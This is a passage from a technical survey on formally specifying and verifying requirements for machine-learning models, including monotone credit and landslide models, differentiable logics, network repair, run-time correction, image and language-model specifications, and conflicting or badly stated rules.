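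A more likely reason is that the constraints conflicted with patterns in the data. In Kumar's additive model, constraining the strength of shaking alone lowered performance by 9.6 points. Stronger shaking makes a slide more likely on the same ground, but the four inputs do not include soil type. Shaking varied across the city, so a certain range of shaking values may mostly come from a district with firmer ground. An unconstrained model can then predict those sites correctly by lowering the predicted risk in that range, which a monotone model cannot do.

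Koklev, by contrast, left an input unconstrained if the evidence for its direction was mixed, which favours constraints that reduce predictive performance only slightly. A bank whose rule comes from a law or a promise to customers can't drop it when it doesn't fit the data, so the bank may lose more performance than Koklev measured in the benchmark.

### Penalties from a differentiable logic

Many requirements don't have an architecture that guarantees them. A more general method is to translate the specification into a penalty that measures how badly the model violates it, and to train the model to reduce this penalty. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for this translation. It gives every formula a number instead of "true" or "false", so training can improve the number in small steps.

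Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, define several such logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The income rule for a score requires r₁ ≤ r₂, where r₁ is the score of the poorer applicant and r₂ that of the richer one. In a logic called DL2, the penalty is the size of the violation:

max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If both scores are positive and r₁ > r₂, the comparison has the truth value 1 − (r₁ − r₂)/(r₁ + r₂), or 0 if that is negative. Subtracting this value from 1 gives the penalty

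(r₁ − r₂)/(r₁ + r₂).

Suppose an applicant who earns 15,000 has a score of 0.20, while one who earns 11,000 and is otherwise identical has 0.60. The DL2 penalty is 0.40 and the fuzzy penalty is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. The two logics disagree more clearly when a second pair is added:

| Pair | Score at 15,000 | Score at 11,000 | DL2 penalty | Fuzzy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
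| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

DL2 penalises pair A five times as heavily as pair B, while the fuzzy logic penalises B more because B's gap is large relative to its scores. If the bank grants loans at 0.50, pair A contains a wrong decision and pair B does not, so DL2 suits this bank better. A third logic, STL, uses r₁ − r₂ even when the difference is negative, which rewards the model for a larger gap once it satisfies the rule.

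The logics also differ in how they combine requirements. To require that both pairs satisfy the rule, DL2 adds the penalties and gets 0.48. Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic, takes the lower truth value, which gives a penalty of 0.67. Improving pair A then has no effect, because only the worst pair counts. A logic has a property called shadow-lifting if improving any part improves the whole. DL2 has this property, but stating the same rule twice doubles its penalty. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof that no differentiable logic can have shadow-lifting, be unaffected by repetition, and let requirements be grouped in any order. While working in Rocq, they found errors in an earlier paper, where they had not scaled the fuzzy comparisons correctly to the range from 0 to 1.

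During training, the algorithm searches for inputs that satisfy the precondition and have a high penalty, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that penalty. It normally also minimises the prediction error, because a model that gives everyone the same score has no penalty even if its predictions are poor. Daggitt and colleagues describe how Vehicle can generate the penalty from the same specification it later sends to a verifier, so the bank has to write the rule only once.

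A low penalty does not prove that a model meets its requirement. An average DL2 penalty of 0.001 over 10,000 pairs could mean that 25 pairs break the rule as badly as pair A and the rest satisfy it. Even a penalty of zero covers only the pairs the algorithm tried, and its search can miss the worst ones. Sartor and colleagues note that penalties are usually applied to records in the dataset, so the rule may fail for applicants unlike those recorded. The translation of the rule into numbers can also be wrong. Affeldt and colleagues leave to future work whether the values of fuzzy logics with numerical comparisons always agree with ordinary true-or-false logic.

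### Repairing a finished network

When a verifier finds counterexamples, the developers can add them to the training data and train again. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) repeatedly use a solver to find monotonicity violations around the training records, then add these violations to the data for the next round of training. They report that this improved the predictions.

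Retraining usually reduces violations without removing them all, as happened when Christakis and colleagues trained game policies on the policies' own failures. To get a guarantee, developers have to keep retraining until a verifier finds a proof, which may never happen. It did happen in the loan-default comparison by Sartor and colleagues, where networks that a solver had certified as monotone reached 65.2% accuracy, almost as much as the best network that was monotone by design.

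*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calculates a change to the weights that is certain to work. The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) shows how. Its score rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls to 0 at x = 2. Suppose the bank requires a score of at least 0.5 for every income from 1 to 2. Write w₁ and w₂ for the output weights, now 1 and −2. The network is linear between 1 and 2, so it satisfies the requirement everywhere in this range if it does so at both ends:

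f(1) = w₁ ≥ 0.5 and f(2) = 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.5.

The requirement covers infinitely many incomes, but it is now expressed as two linear inequalities, and standard software can find the smallest change that satisfies them. In this example, that change raises w₁ to 1.25 and leaves w₂ as it was, so f(1) = 1.25 and f(2) = 0.5.

The repair also raises all other applicants' scores below x = 1 by 25%, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the lowest income that gets a loan drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The repaired score still decreases as income rises from 1 to 2, because the requirement did not include monotonicity. To make f monotone, the bank would instead require both slopes, w₁ and w₁ + w₂, to be non-negative. Raising w₂ from −2 to −1 achieves this and leaves the score flat above x = 1.

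Changing the weights of an earlier layer would normally move the points where units switch on or off. The method avoids this by giving the network a fixed set of weights that determines which units are on and an adjustable set that calculates the values. The linear pieces then stay in place, so the method only needs to check their corners within the required region. The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces, which can be enormous when many inputs vary.

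Repair is generally harder than verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places repair in a higher complexity class than checking monotonicity, because repair requires determining whether some set of weights works for all inputs, and weights in different layers multiply each other. Changing only one layer keeps the calculation linear, but a suitable change to that layer may not exist. Researchers are still extending these methods, for example to fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

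### Correcting outputs at run time

A rule on single inputs is easy to enforce without changing the model. For "no income, no loan", the bank's software refuses the loan if the income is 0, regardless of the model's output. This filter guarantees that the rule holds for any model, including one that the bank cannot inspect.

Three of Kumar's four rules are of this kind. A filter could change every predicted slide to "no slide" where groundwater is deeper than five metres, or where shaking is weak and the nearest open edge is far away. Kumar's XGBoost model with monotone constraints already satisfied the remaining rule, that stronger shaking never lowers the risk. Adding the filter to this model would satisfy all four. The shaking rule would still hold because the filter only lowers predictions and, where it depends on shaking, applies only when shaking is weak.

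The income rule is more difficult because it concerns pairs of applicants. The software could compare each applicant with earlier ones, but then the decision would depend on who applied first. It therefore has to run the model on hypothetical applicants with other incomes. For each applicant, it can output either

- the lowest score that the model gives at this income or any higher one (the lower envelope), or
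- the highest score that it gives at this income or any lower one (the upper envelope).

Both are monotone. As income rises, the lower envelope takes the minimum over fewer incomes, so it can't fall, and the upper envelope takes the maximum over more. These are the results for applicants with little debt and no late payments in the two-tree loan model, which grants loans when the score is above 0:

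| Income | Original score | Lower envelope | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 12,000 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 12,000 to 29,999 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 30,000 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the lower envelope, the bank refuses loans to the poorest group, and with the upper envelope, it grants loans to the middle group. Both satisfy the income rule, so the bank has to decide which error it prefers.

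A tree ensemble's score changes only at the income thresholds in its trees, so one run for each range between thresholds is enough, or at most three in this example. For a ReLU network, Sivaraman and colleagues use a solver to find the highest or lowest score. This took a few seconds per prediction on a dataset of cars' fuel economy, while finding the worst violation anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes. The search for a single prediction is faster because one of the two inputs being compared is already known. If the score must be monotone in several features, the solver has to vary them together, since combining separate envelopes for each feature does not guarantee a monotone result.

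The corrections hardly affected prediction quality. For fuel economy, the mean squared error was 9.33 before correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after, depending on which inputs the model had to be monotone in. Accuracy stayed at 85% for predicting heart disease and 84% for predicting high income.

However, an envelope can spread an isolated fault. If a loan model was trained on little data for incomes around 190,000 and wrongly gives a low score there, the lower envelope gives a score at least that low to every otherwise identical applicant who earns less. The bank should check how often the envelope changes a decision, and retrain the model if it often does.

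## Requirements for images, text and language models

A network that reads traffic signs should label every stop sign as a stop sign. The precondition of this rule is that the image shows a stop sign, but no known formula over pixel values picks out those images, since the sign may be tilted, far away or half hidden by a branch. The income rule for a loan model can be stated as a comparison because incomes and debts have a meaning of their own. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the formula that images lack.

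### A second network as the precondition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, used another network in place of the formula. Suppose f controls a car and g is a separate network that outputs "yes" when it detects a stop sign. The requirement becomes

for all x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. A verifier can translate g into arithmetic just as it does f, so checking the requirement is a query about two networks that receive the same input. Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to accept such queries.

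A proof then guarantees that f brakes whenever g detects a sign. If g fails to detect a faded sign, the requirement does not constrain f on that image. If g detects a sign in random noise, the verifier may return a counterexample that contains no sign. The most dangerous case is a sign that both networks fail to detect, because the proof succeeds and the car drives on. For this reason, Xie and colleagues advise developers to train g on different data from f and preferably give it a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply specification networks.

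Their experiments used very small networks. For handwritten digits, f and g each had three hidden layers of 10 units. For ten kinds of German traffic sign, on images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, f had three layers of 12 units and g had three layers of 5. For each class, the rule required f to output that class whenever g recognised it. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied their rules. The verifier found a counterexample for every digit network except one, on which it timed out after half an hour.

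Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains why the proofs succeeded. Another possible reason is that such a rule is easier to satisfy when g outputs "yes" less often, and is trivially true if g never does. Anyone who relies on such a proof should also measure how many real stop signs g detects.

A specification network can also exclude meaningless inputs. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and a verifier that searches all of them tends to return static as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly for inputs unlike its training data. They then required the classifier to be confident in its answer whenever the autoencoder's output was within a distance ε of the input. None of the counterexamples found without the autoencoder resembled a digit, but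 the examples they show from searches with it look like handwriting, which makes them more useful to a developer who wants to fix the network.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

An expert may not be able to define a truck in pixels but knows that trucks have wheels and no ears. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language for requirements of this kind, such as

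if f predicts "truck", then wheels > ears,

which means that wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. To measure how strongly a concept is present, they used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP converts both images and text into lists of 512 numbers, or vectors, and a picture and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions.

The classifier they checked was a ResNet18, a widely used image network, which also converts each image into an internal vector w before its last layer chooses a class. The procedure has three steps:

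1. Average CLIP's vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction q for each concept.
2. Use training images to fit a linear translation z = Mw + d from the classifier's vectors to CLIP's.
3. Define the strength of a concept as the cosine of the angle between z and q, which is z·q / (|z||q|).

The comparison "wheels > ears" then becomes

z·q_wheels / |q_wheels| > z·q_ears / |q_ears|,

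because the length of z appears on both sides and cancels out. This inequality is linear in w, and so is the classifier's last layer. A standard solver can therefore check the requirement in seconds without analysing the layers that turn pixels into w.

The solver must also be given a set of vectors w to search. For each class, Mangal and colleagues took the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the images that the classifier assigned to the class, and searched the resulting box. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" failed by a wide margin. Smaller boxes, each covering a group of similar images, reduced the violations. Two of the eleven boxes for trucks and one of the ten for cars had no violations, but each of these three contained only a single vector, so a proof over it covers no more than a test on one image.

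Many of the violations may not matter, because a box in 512 dimensions contains vectors that no real picture produces. Mangal and colleagues often traced violations to such vectors. The proofs also depend on how well CLIP represents each concept and on the imperfect translation from the ResNet18's space into CLIP's. In one test, CLIP correctly labelled a picture of a plane that the ResNet18 had labelled a ship. But when Mangal and colleagues translated the ResNet18's vector for that picture into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also labelled it a ship.

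### Patterns of internal activations

In a ReLU network, each image switches some units on and leaves others off, and images of the same class often share much of this pattern. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, used such patterns as preconditions. For the digit 1 and a threshold δ, their method runs the network on all training images of a 1. It requires a unit to be on if it was on for at least a share δ of these images, and off if it was on for at most 1 − δ of them. All other units may be in either state. The specification is then

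for all x: if x follows the pattern for 1, then f(x) = 1.

Each unit whose state the pattern fixes becomes linear, which makes the verifier's work easier. The choice of δ determines how many images the pattern covers. These are the results for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that includes 1,135 ones:

| δ | Ones that follow the pattern for 1 | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
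|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each condition alone excludes at most 1 percent of the training images, but together the conditions exclude 16 percent of the test images of the digit 1. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that every input that follows this pattern for 1 gets the label 1, whether or not it resembles any training image, and that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1.00, they could construct an input that followed both patterns for any two digits.

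Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it comes from the network under test, so it defines what this network treats as a 1. If the network has learned to read a certain style of 7 as a 1, its pattern for 1 may include those sevens, and the proof then guarantees that the network will misclassify them. The specification can show that the network's last layers agree with its earlier layers, but the evidence that the pattern matches real images of the digit comes from labelled test images.

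Removing conditions from a pattern makes it cover more images, so later work looked for the smallest pattern that still guarantees the label. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes an algorithm that checks every candidate with a verifier. This is too slow for large networks, so the paper also describes faster methods that estimate which units matter. For state-of-the-art networks, the estimated patterns capture important hidden features and concepts the network has learned, but formally verifying them remained impractical.

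### What people can still recognise

A tester can blur a photograph and require the model's answer to stay the same, but has to decide how much blur is reasonable. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base this limit on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's either.

Hu and colleagues measured the size of a change with VIF, an existing score that estimates how much visual information survives. The visual change is 1 − VIF, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. About 2,000 people then saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each image showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of distortion, including frost, blur and poor contrast. For each kind, the researchers found the lowest level of change at which a statistical test detected a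 drop in people's performance.

For frost, this gave two requirements:

- The model's accuracy on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals.
- The share of answers that frost leaves unchanged, for a visual change of up to 0.91, must be at least as high as for barely visible frost.

The second requirement needs no correct labels, so an operator can check it on new images. Both are requirements on a population, since they concern averages over many images.

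None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but some failures were small. Frost lowered a ResNet50's accuracy from 99.6 to 99.1 percent. The accuracy of RLAT, a model tested on a different dataset with smaller images, fell from 99.5 to 94.1 percent. In a few cases, the measured share of unchanged answers exceeded the required level, but not by enough to rule out chance.

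The thresholds don't carry over to other kinds of image. On the dataset with smaller images, both limits for frost were 0.61. The thresholds also depend on the size of the human experiment, because a statistical test with fewer participants detects only larger drops. A small experiment therefore overestimates what people tolerate and makes the requirement stricter for the model. Because accuracy is averaged over all the test images, a model could fail on most heavily frosted images and still come close to the required accuracy if the tester generated mostly light frost.

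### Probability bounds for language models

Text has the same problem as images, since no formula picks out all the prompts that ask for medical advice or all the answers that are safe. Language models are also too large for exact verifiers to give useful results, and companies often keep their parameters secret. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses one applicant a loan and grants it to a poorer applicant may reverse both answers on the next run. Requirements for these models are therefore usually about probabilities.

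Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, created a programming language for such requirements. A Lumos program describes how to draw random prompts, runs the model, and states what counts as a success. In simplified notation, the income rule could look like this:

```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
v  := sample(meas(pairs))
r1 := L("Should the bank grant this loan? " + first(v))
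r2 := L("Should the bank grant this loan? " + second(v))
toEstimate(not (J(r1) = 0 and J(r2) = 1))
```

Each item in `pairs` contains two descriptions of an applicant, the second with a lower income, and `meas` sets the probability of each pair. `L` is the language model. `J` is the judge, a separate program that returns 1 if an answer grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. The first line sets the number of independent samples to 200 and the confidence to 95 percent.

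Lumos generates prompts from a graph. For a medical test, the nodes are drugs and diseases, and the edges record which drug treats or worsens which disease. A program samples a drug, a disease it treats and a disease it worsens, then asks the model which drug treats the first disease and worsens the second. The graph contains the right answer, so a simple text comparison can check the response. For conversations, the nodes are questions, and edges connect related ones. A program follows these edges to choose the questions and counts the conversation as a success only if every answer is safe.

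In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated street scenes in heavy rain to Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and text, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. The model answered 12 of the 200 prompts correctly (6 percent).

The Clopper–Pearson method calculates which true success rates are compatible with this count:

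- If the true rate were just over 3 percent, 12 or more correct answers would occur only 2.5 percent of the time.
- If it were just over 10 percent, 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs between these two rates, from 0.03 to 0.10. If somebody repeated the procedure many times, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. This guarantee applies to each interval separately. Chaudhary and colleagues calculated twelve intervals for their driving tests, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses its true rate can be as high as 46 percent.

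The interval applies only to prompts from this simulator, with this question and the chosen mix of scenes, and results in real rain may be quite different. It also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model makes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the result as a critical safety failure, but the wrong answers here were refusals to turn on a clear road, for example because of poor visibility. A model that always answered yes would score 100 percent. In a different test, a model called Llava made the more dangerous kind of error when it faced a barrier and answered that the road was clear.

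Demonstrating a high level of safety requires many samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model's answers are safe at least 99 percent of the time, a tester needs 299 prompts in a row without a failure. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

More samples do not correct a bad judge. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2 percent of prompts, and the judge detects 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the safe answers. The measured failure rate is then

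0.02 · 0.80 + 0.98 · 0.05 = 0.065.

Three quarters of the reported failures are false alarms, and a larger sample would narrow the interval around 6.5 percent without correcting for them. Anyone who publishes such a bound should therefore also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

This matters especially for tests of whether a model follows its developer's published description of its intended behaviour. The tests described in the section on testing, which are based on safety claims in model documentation, check whether the model refuses certain prompts, and a judge can usually recognise a refusal. A statement such as "the model should be honest about uncertainty" requires much more interpretation, so disagreement between judge and model may come from the wording of the statement.

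### Exact bounds for a single prompt

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a prompt satisfies a rule. Sampling one answer per prompt, by contrast, can miss answers that the model gives rarely. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the possible answers form a tree. The method starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then explores the tree. It adds the probability of each complete answer that satisfies the rule to the lower bound, and subtracts the probability of each violation from the upper bound. If it has found satisfying answers with a total probability of 0.70 and violations with a total probability of 0.10, the true value lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The search can stop at any point and the bounds will still be valid.

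The rule must be a safety property, meaning that no later text can undo a violation. One example is "the answer never contains a private email address". Once such an address appears, the method can discard every continuation at once.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined this method with random prompts designed to extract email addresses. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the average bounds on the probability of keeping the address private were 0.52 and 0.76. When they sampled one answer per prompt with the model's usual settings, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. The exact bounds cover everything the model could generate, while the sampled result reflects the usual settings, which favour some answers over others. A developer who controls the settings may care more about the sampled result, and one who releases the model for others to run may care more about the exact bounds.

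### Written policies as logic

A bank's chatbot has to follow the bank's lending policy. Parts of that policy are precise enough for an SMT solver, even though the chatbot's answers are in ordinary language. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model translates a written policy into SMT-LIB, the standard input format of these solvers, and keeps a plain-language version of each rule next to the formula. Automated Reasoning checks, a service on Amazon's Bedrock platform, is based on this approach.

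Take the rule that no loan may exceed five times the applicant's yearly income. A customer who earns 30,000 asks about borrowing 200,000, and the chatbot replies that this is allowed. A program translates the conversation into the facts income = 30,000 and amount = 200,000 and the claim "allowed". The solver can then run two checks:

| Policy and facts with the claim | Policy and facts with its negation | Conclusion |
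|---|---|---|
| impossible | possible | the answer contradicts the policy |
| possible | impossible | the answer follows from the policy |
| possible | possible | the policy does not settle the question |
| impossible | impossible | the policy and the facts contradict each other |

The first row applies here because 200,000 is more than 150,000. The last row is a reason to run both checks. If two rules in the policy conflict for this customer, a program that ran only the second check would report that every answer follows from the policy.

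The solver's reasoning is exact, but both translations can be wrong. Suppose the formula forbids loans of at least five times the income instead of more than five times. It gives the right result for the customer above and for most others, but the wrong one for somebody who earns 50,000 and wants exactly 250,000. Checking the solver's verdicts on typical cases would not reveal the mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions a learned verifier for detecting incorrect translations that leave the verdict unchanged.

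Staff can review the translated policy once, before the bank uses it, but they cannot review the translation of every conversation. Translation is easier when a language model acts through tools, because a command to pay out a loan already contains the amount and the account as separate values. *LEANGUARD* checks each such command before it takes effect, using a reviewed policy, trusted information about the current state, and the record of earlier actions. The checking procedure comes with a proof. Like the filter for "no income, no loan", it works whatever the model proposes, but it can only enforce the rules in the formal policy and relies on the trusted information being correct. If the bank's database contains the wrong income, the check may approve a loan that the policy forbids.

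## How a stated requirement can be wrong

Staff can translate a policy into logic correctly and still produce a rule that nobody wants applied. A verifier can't catch this because it only checks the model against the formula. The people who write the rules have to catch these errors, some of which are common enough to look for.

### Inputs that move together

An applicant earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,200 on debt. The bank's model receives the income i and the ratio r of debt payments to income, here 30%. If the applicant gets a raise to 5,000, r falls to 24%. A test of the income rule that raises i to 5,000 but holds r at 30% also raises the debt payments to 1,500, which is 300 a month more than the applicant pays.

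Rules on the separate inputs can still be enough. Suppose the score f(i, r) never falls as i rises and never rises as r rises. Then

f(4000, 0.30) ≤ f(5000, 0.30) ≤ f(5000, 0.24).

In the credit benchmark, Koklev required that a higher income never increase the predicted risk and that a higher debt-to-income ratio never decrease it. If debt stays the same, a pay raise increases income and lowers the ratio, so the two constraints together guarantee that the raise never counts against the applicant. This reasoning changes one input at a time, passing through an intermediate applicant with the new income and the old ratio. That applicant doesn't have to exist, as long as the model obeys both constraints there.

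The argument fails if the real change moves one of the inputs in the unfavourable direction. Suppose another model receives yearly income and savings as a share of yearly income, and more of either must never lower the score. An applicant with 12,000 in savings gets a raise from 48,000 to 60,000, so the share falls from 25% to 20%. The score

income/400,000 + share

obeys both rules, yet it drops from 0.37 to 0.35. Proofs of the two separate rules would succeed, and the bank would still penalise the raise.

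Conversely, a model can break a separate rule and treat the real change correctly. Take the score 1 − 2r − i/50,000:

| Applicant | Income | Ratio | Payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the raise | 4,000 | 30% | 1,200 | 0.32 |
| income changed alone | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 | 0.30 |
| after the raise | 5,000 | 24% | 1,200 | 0.42 |

A verifier would report the first two rows as a counterexample, but the raise increases the score by 0.10. With a different model the raise might lower the score, and the first two rows could not show that either, because the applicant after the raise appears in neither. If p is the fixed payment, the effect of a small raise is

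∂f/∂i − (p/i²) · ∂f/∂r,

and the separate rule for income concerns only the first term. The second term vanishes for applicants without debt. Their ratio is zero before and after, so changing income alone is the real change, and their score does fall, from 0.92 to 0.90. The counterexample thus points to a real fault, though not for the applicant it describes.

It is safer to state the requirement in terms of income i and payment p and calculate the ratio r = p/i from them. A test program only has to recompute r after changing i. A solver can also handle this for a tree ensemble, because a split such as r < 0.28 becomes p < 0.28 · i, which is still linear. A neural network multiplies r by its weights, so the division stays in the query, and a verifier limited to linear arithmetic can't handle it.

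### Counterexamples unlike any real case

Solvers search the whole permitted range of inputs, including many combinations that never occur. Varshney and colleagues show two images, both meaningless blobs, that a tree ensemble classifies differently, one as a 3 and the other as an 8. They consider such pairs weak evidence of a fault. For any altered image, Seshia asks whether the alteration can occur in practice and how it affects the system that contains the network. In a simulated braking system, Seshia marks one misclassification as no concern and another as a real hazard.

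There are also reasons to take strange counterexamples seriously. Kumar describes an earlier earthquake model that behaved unphysically only in regions with little data, "precisely the regions where reliable predictions matter most". Training hardly constrains a model there, and a bank that starts lending to a new group of customers may suddenly need predictions in such a region. A solver also returns whichever counterexample it reaches first, so one odd case doesn't show that the others are odd.

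Sparse data does not fully explain every violation. Kumar distinguishes regions with no training data from regions where the data contradicts the model. The violation on flat ground far from any open edge is of the second kind. Only one training site meets that rule's precondition, and it did not slide, but the model predicts a slide at the counterexample.

A bank should also separate impossible applicants from rare ones. Nobody aged 20 has been employed for 15 years, so the precondition should exclude that combination. An applicant who earns 190,000 and has 15 late payments is possible but rare, so the income rule should hold for them. The bank can't tell the two cases apart from its records, because neither applicant appears in them.

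Varshney and colleagues developed two ways to steer the search towards realistic cases. The first uses the thresholds in the trees to divide each feature's range into intervals, calculates the share of records in each interval, and looks for the pair of inputs with the highest product of these shares. The second uses an SMT solver to find boxes that contain no records, such as "income under 2,000 and amount over 250,000", and excludes them from the main search.

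| Search | Mean distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0.57 |
| Avoids empty boxes | 0.31 |
| Prefers common values | 0.26 |
| Does both | 0.17 |

The combined search ended closer to the data than the plain search in about 86% of comparisons and farther away in about 12%.

Multiplying the shares treats the inputs as independent, and Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well when the inputs are strongly linked. For example, low incomes and large loans may both be common even if no applicant combines them. Excluding empty boxes helps with this, but a result of "no counterexample" then covers only the remaining space. A preference for common values doesn't have this limitation because it affects only which counterexample the solver returns. If there is none, the result is still a proof for all inputs. The bank can use the exclusions to decide which faults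 to fix first, but should leave them out of the final proof.

Simpler models may also have fewer such faults. Naik and colleagues trained tree ensembles on census records, using increasingly strong penalties for complexity. As the penalty grew, the number of regions where a chosen input could substantially change the output tended to fall, while predictive performance barely changed.

### Relations that change direction

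Some inputs have no single right direction. Large population studies have repeatedly found higher death rates among underweight people and among severely obese people than among those in between. A rule that a higher body-mass index must never lower the predicted risk would therefore be wrong. Suppose three groups of equal size have the following risks:

| Group | True risk | Best fit that never decreases |
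|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 6% | 4.5% |
| Middle | 3% | 4.5% |
| Severely obese | 5% | 5% |

The constrained model can't distinguish underweight people from the middle group, yet a verifier would confirm that it meets its specification. A better specification would require that the risk not rise with the index below some turning point and not fall with it above that point. Writing this specification requires knowing where the turning point lies, which may differ with age. If nobody knows, it is better to leave the input unconstrained.

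Koklev required clear evidence for a constraint's direction and also checked that the order of the numbers in each column was meaningful. In the Taiwanese credit-card data, a higher payment code means a longer delay, so a constraint makes sense. If a column recorded housing as 1 for owners, 2 for tenants and 3 for people living with their parents, the order of the numbers would have no meaning. Koklev did not constrain categorical inputs of this kind.

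These precautions don't guarantee that every constraint is right. Of the 41 constraints on the Polish companies' financial ratios, 36 required that a higher value never raise the predicted risk. Besides the losses described earlier, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the few companies that fail, dropped by 14–16%. Koklev's explanation is that constraints reduce performance more when they conflict with the true relations or when the constrained inputs are especially informative. The overall loss doesn't show which of the 41 constraints caused it, but removing them one at a time might.

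A pattern in the data that violates a constraint doesn't prove the constraint wrong. At Christchurch, for example, predicted risk dips under stronger shaking, which contradicts soil physics. To reject a constraint, an analyst needs a reason for the pattern as well as the records that show it.

### Requirements that contradict each other

Suppose a bank adopts three rules for small loans:

- Student scheme: grant a loan to anyone with an income under 12,000, no debt and no late payments.
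- Income floor: refuse anyone who earns under 18,000 and does not qualify for the scheme.
- Income rule: if an applicant gets a refusal, so does anyone who differs only in having a lower income.

Any two of these rules are compatible. A model that refuses everybody satisfies the floor and the income rule, and one that grants every loan satisfies the scheme and the income rule. A model can also follow the scheme and the floor exactly as written. But no model satisfies all three, and an SMT solver can show this before the bank trains anything. The query looks for two applicants who differ only in income, where the scheme requires a loan for the poorer one and the floor requires a refusal for the richer one:

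```
(declare-const low Real)
(declare-const high Real)
(declare-const debt Real)
(declare-const late Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 low) (< low high)))
; the scheme applies to the poorer applicant
(assert (and (< low 12000.0) (= debt 0.0) (= late 0.0)))
; the floor applies to the richer one
(assert (and (< high 18000.0)
             (not (and (< high 12000.0)
                       (= debt 0.0) (= late 0.0)))))
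(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat" and can give, as an example, incomes of 11,000 and 15,000 with no debt or late payments. The income rule forbids this pair of decisions. The query contains no model, so the result holds for every model.

With a longer list of rules, the bank can enter these two applicants into a solver, represent their decisions as unknown yes-or-no variables, and assert every rule for them. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", and many solvers can also list a contradictory subset of the assertions, which narrows down the rules to reconsider. If several rules compare applicants, a conflict may involve a chain of three or more people, which a search over pairs would miss.

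The bank could resolve the conflict by adding scheme membership as a fourth input. The income rule would then compare only applicants with the same membership status, so all three rules could hold together. However, a student whose income rises from 11,000 to 15,000 would leave the scheme and still lose the loan. The bank has to decide whether to accept this result.

A similar query finds redundant rules, such as Kumar's rule for flat ground, which the broader distance rule already implies. Kumar kept it to check whether violations still occur where a slide is least plausible.

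### Requirements inferred from a model or from data

Verification requires the precise definition that people who turn to machine learning lack, which *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Some researchers therefore extract specifications from the trained model. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and four hidden units:

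N₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), N₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
N₃ = ReLU(0.5N₁ − 0.2N₂), N₄ = ReLU(−0.5N₁ + 0.1N₂)

The outputs are y₁ = N₃ − N₄ and y₂ = N₄ − N₃, and the network predicts class 1 if y₁ > y₂. For the input (1, −1), N₁ and N₃ are on and the other two units are off. The method starts from this pattern and drops conditions, beginning with the last layer, while a verifier checks that the remaining ones still guarantee class 1. Two conditions remain, N₁ on and N₂ off, which give the specification

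if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then the network predicts class 1.

It holds because N₃ then equals 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and N₄ is 0. A faster method records which units are on for each of many inputs, fits a decision tree that predicts the output from these on/off states, and passes the tree's rules to the verifier.

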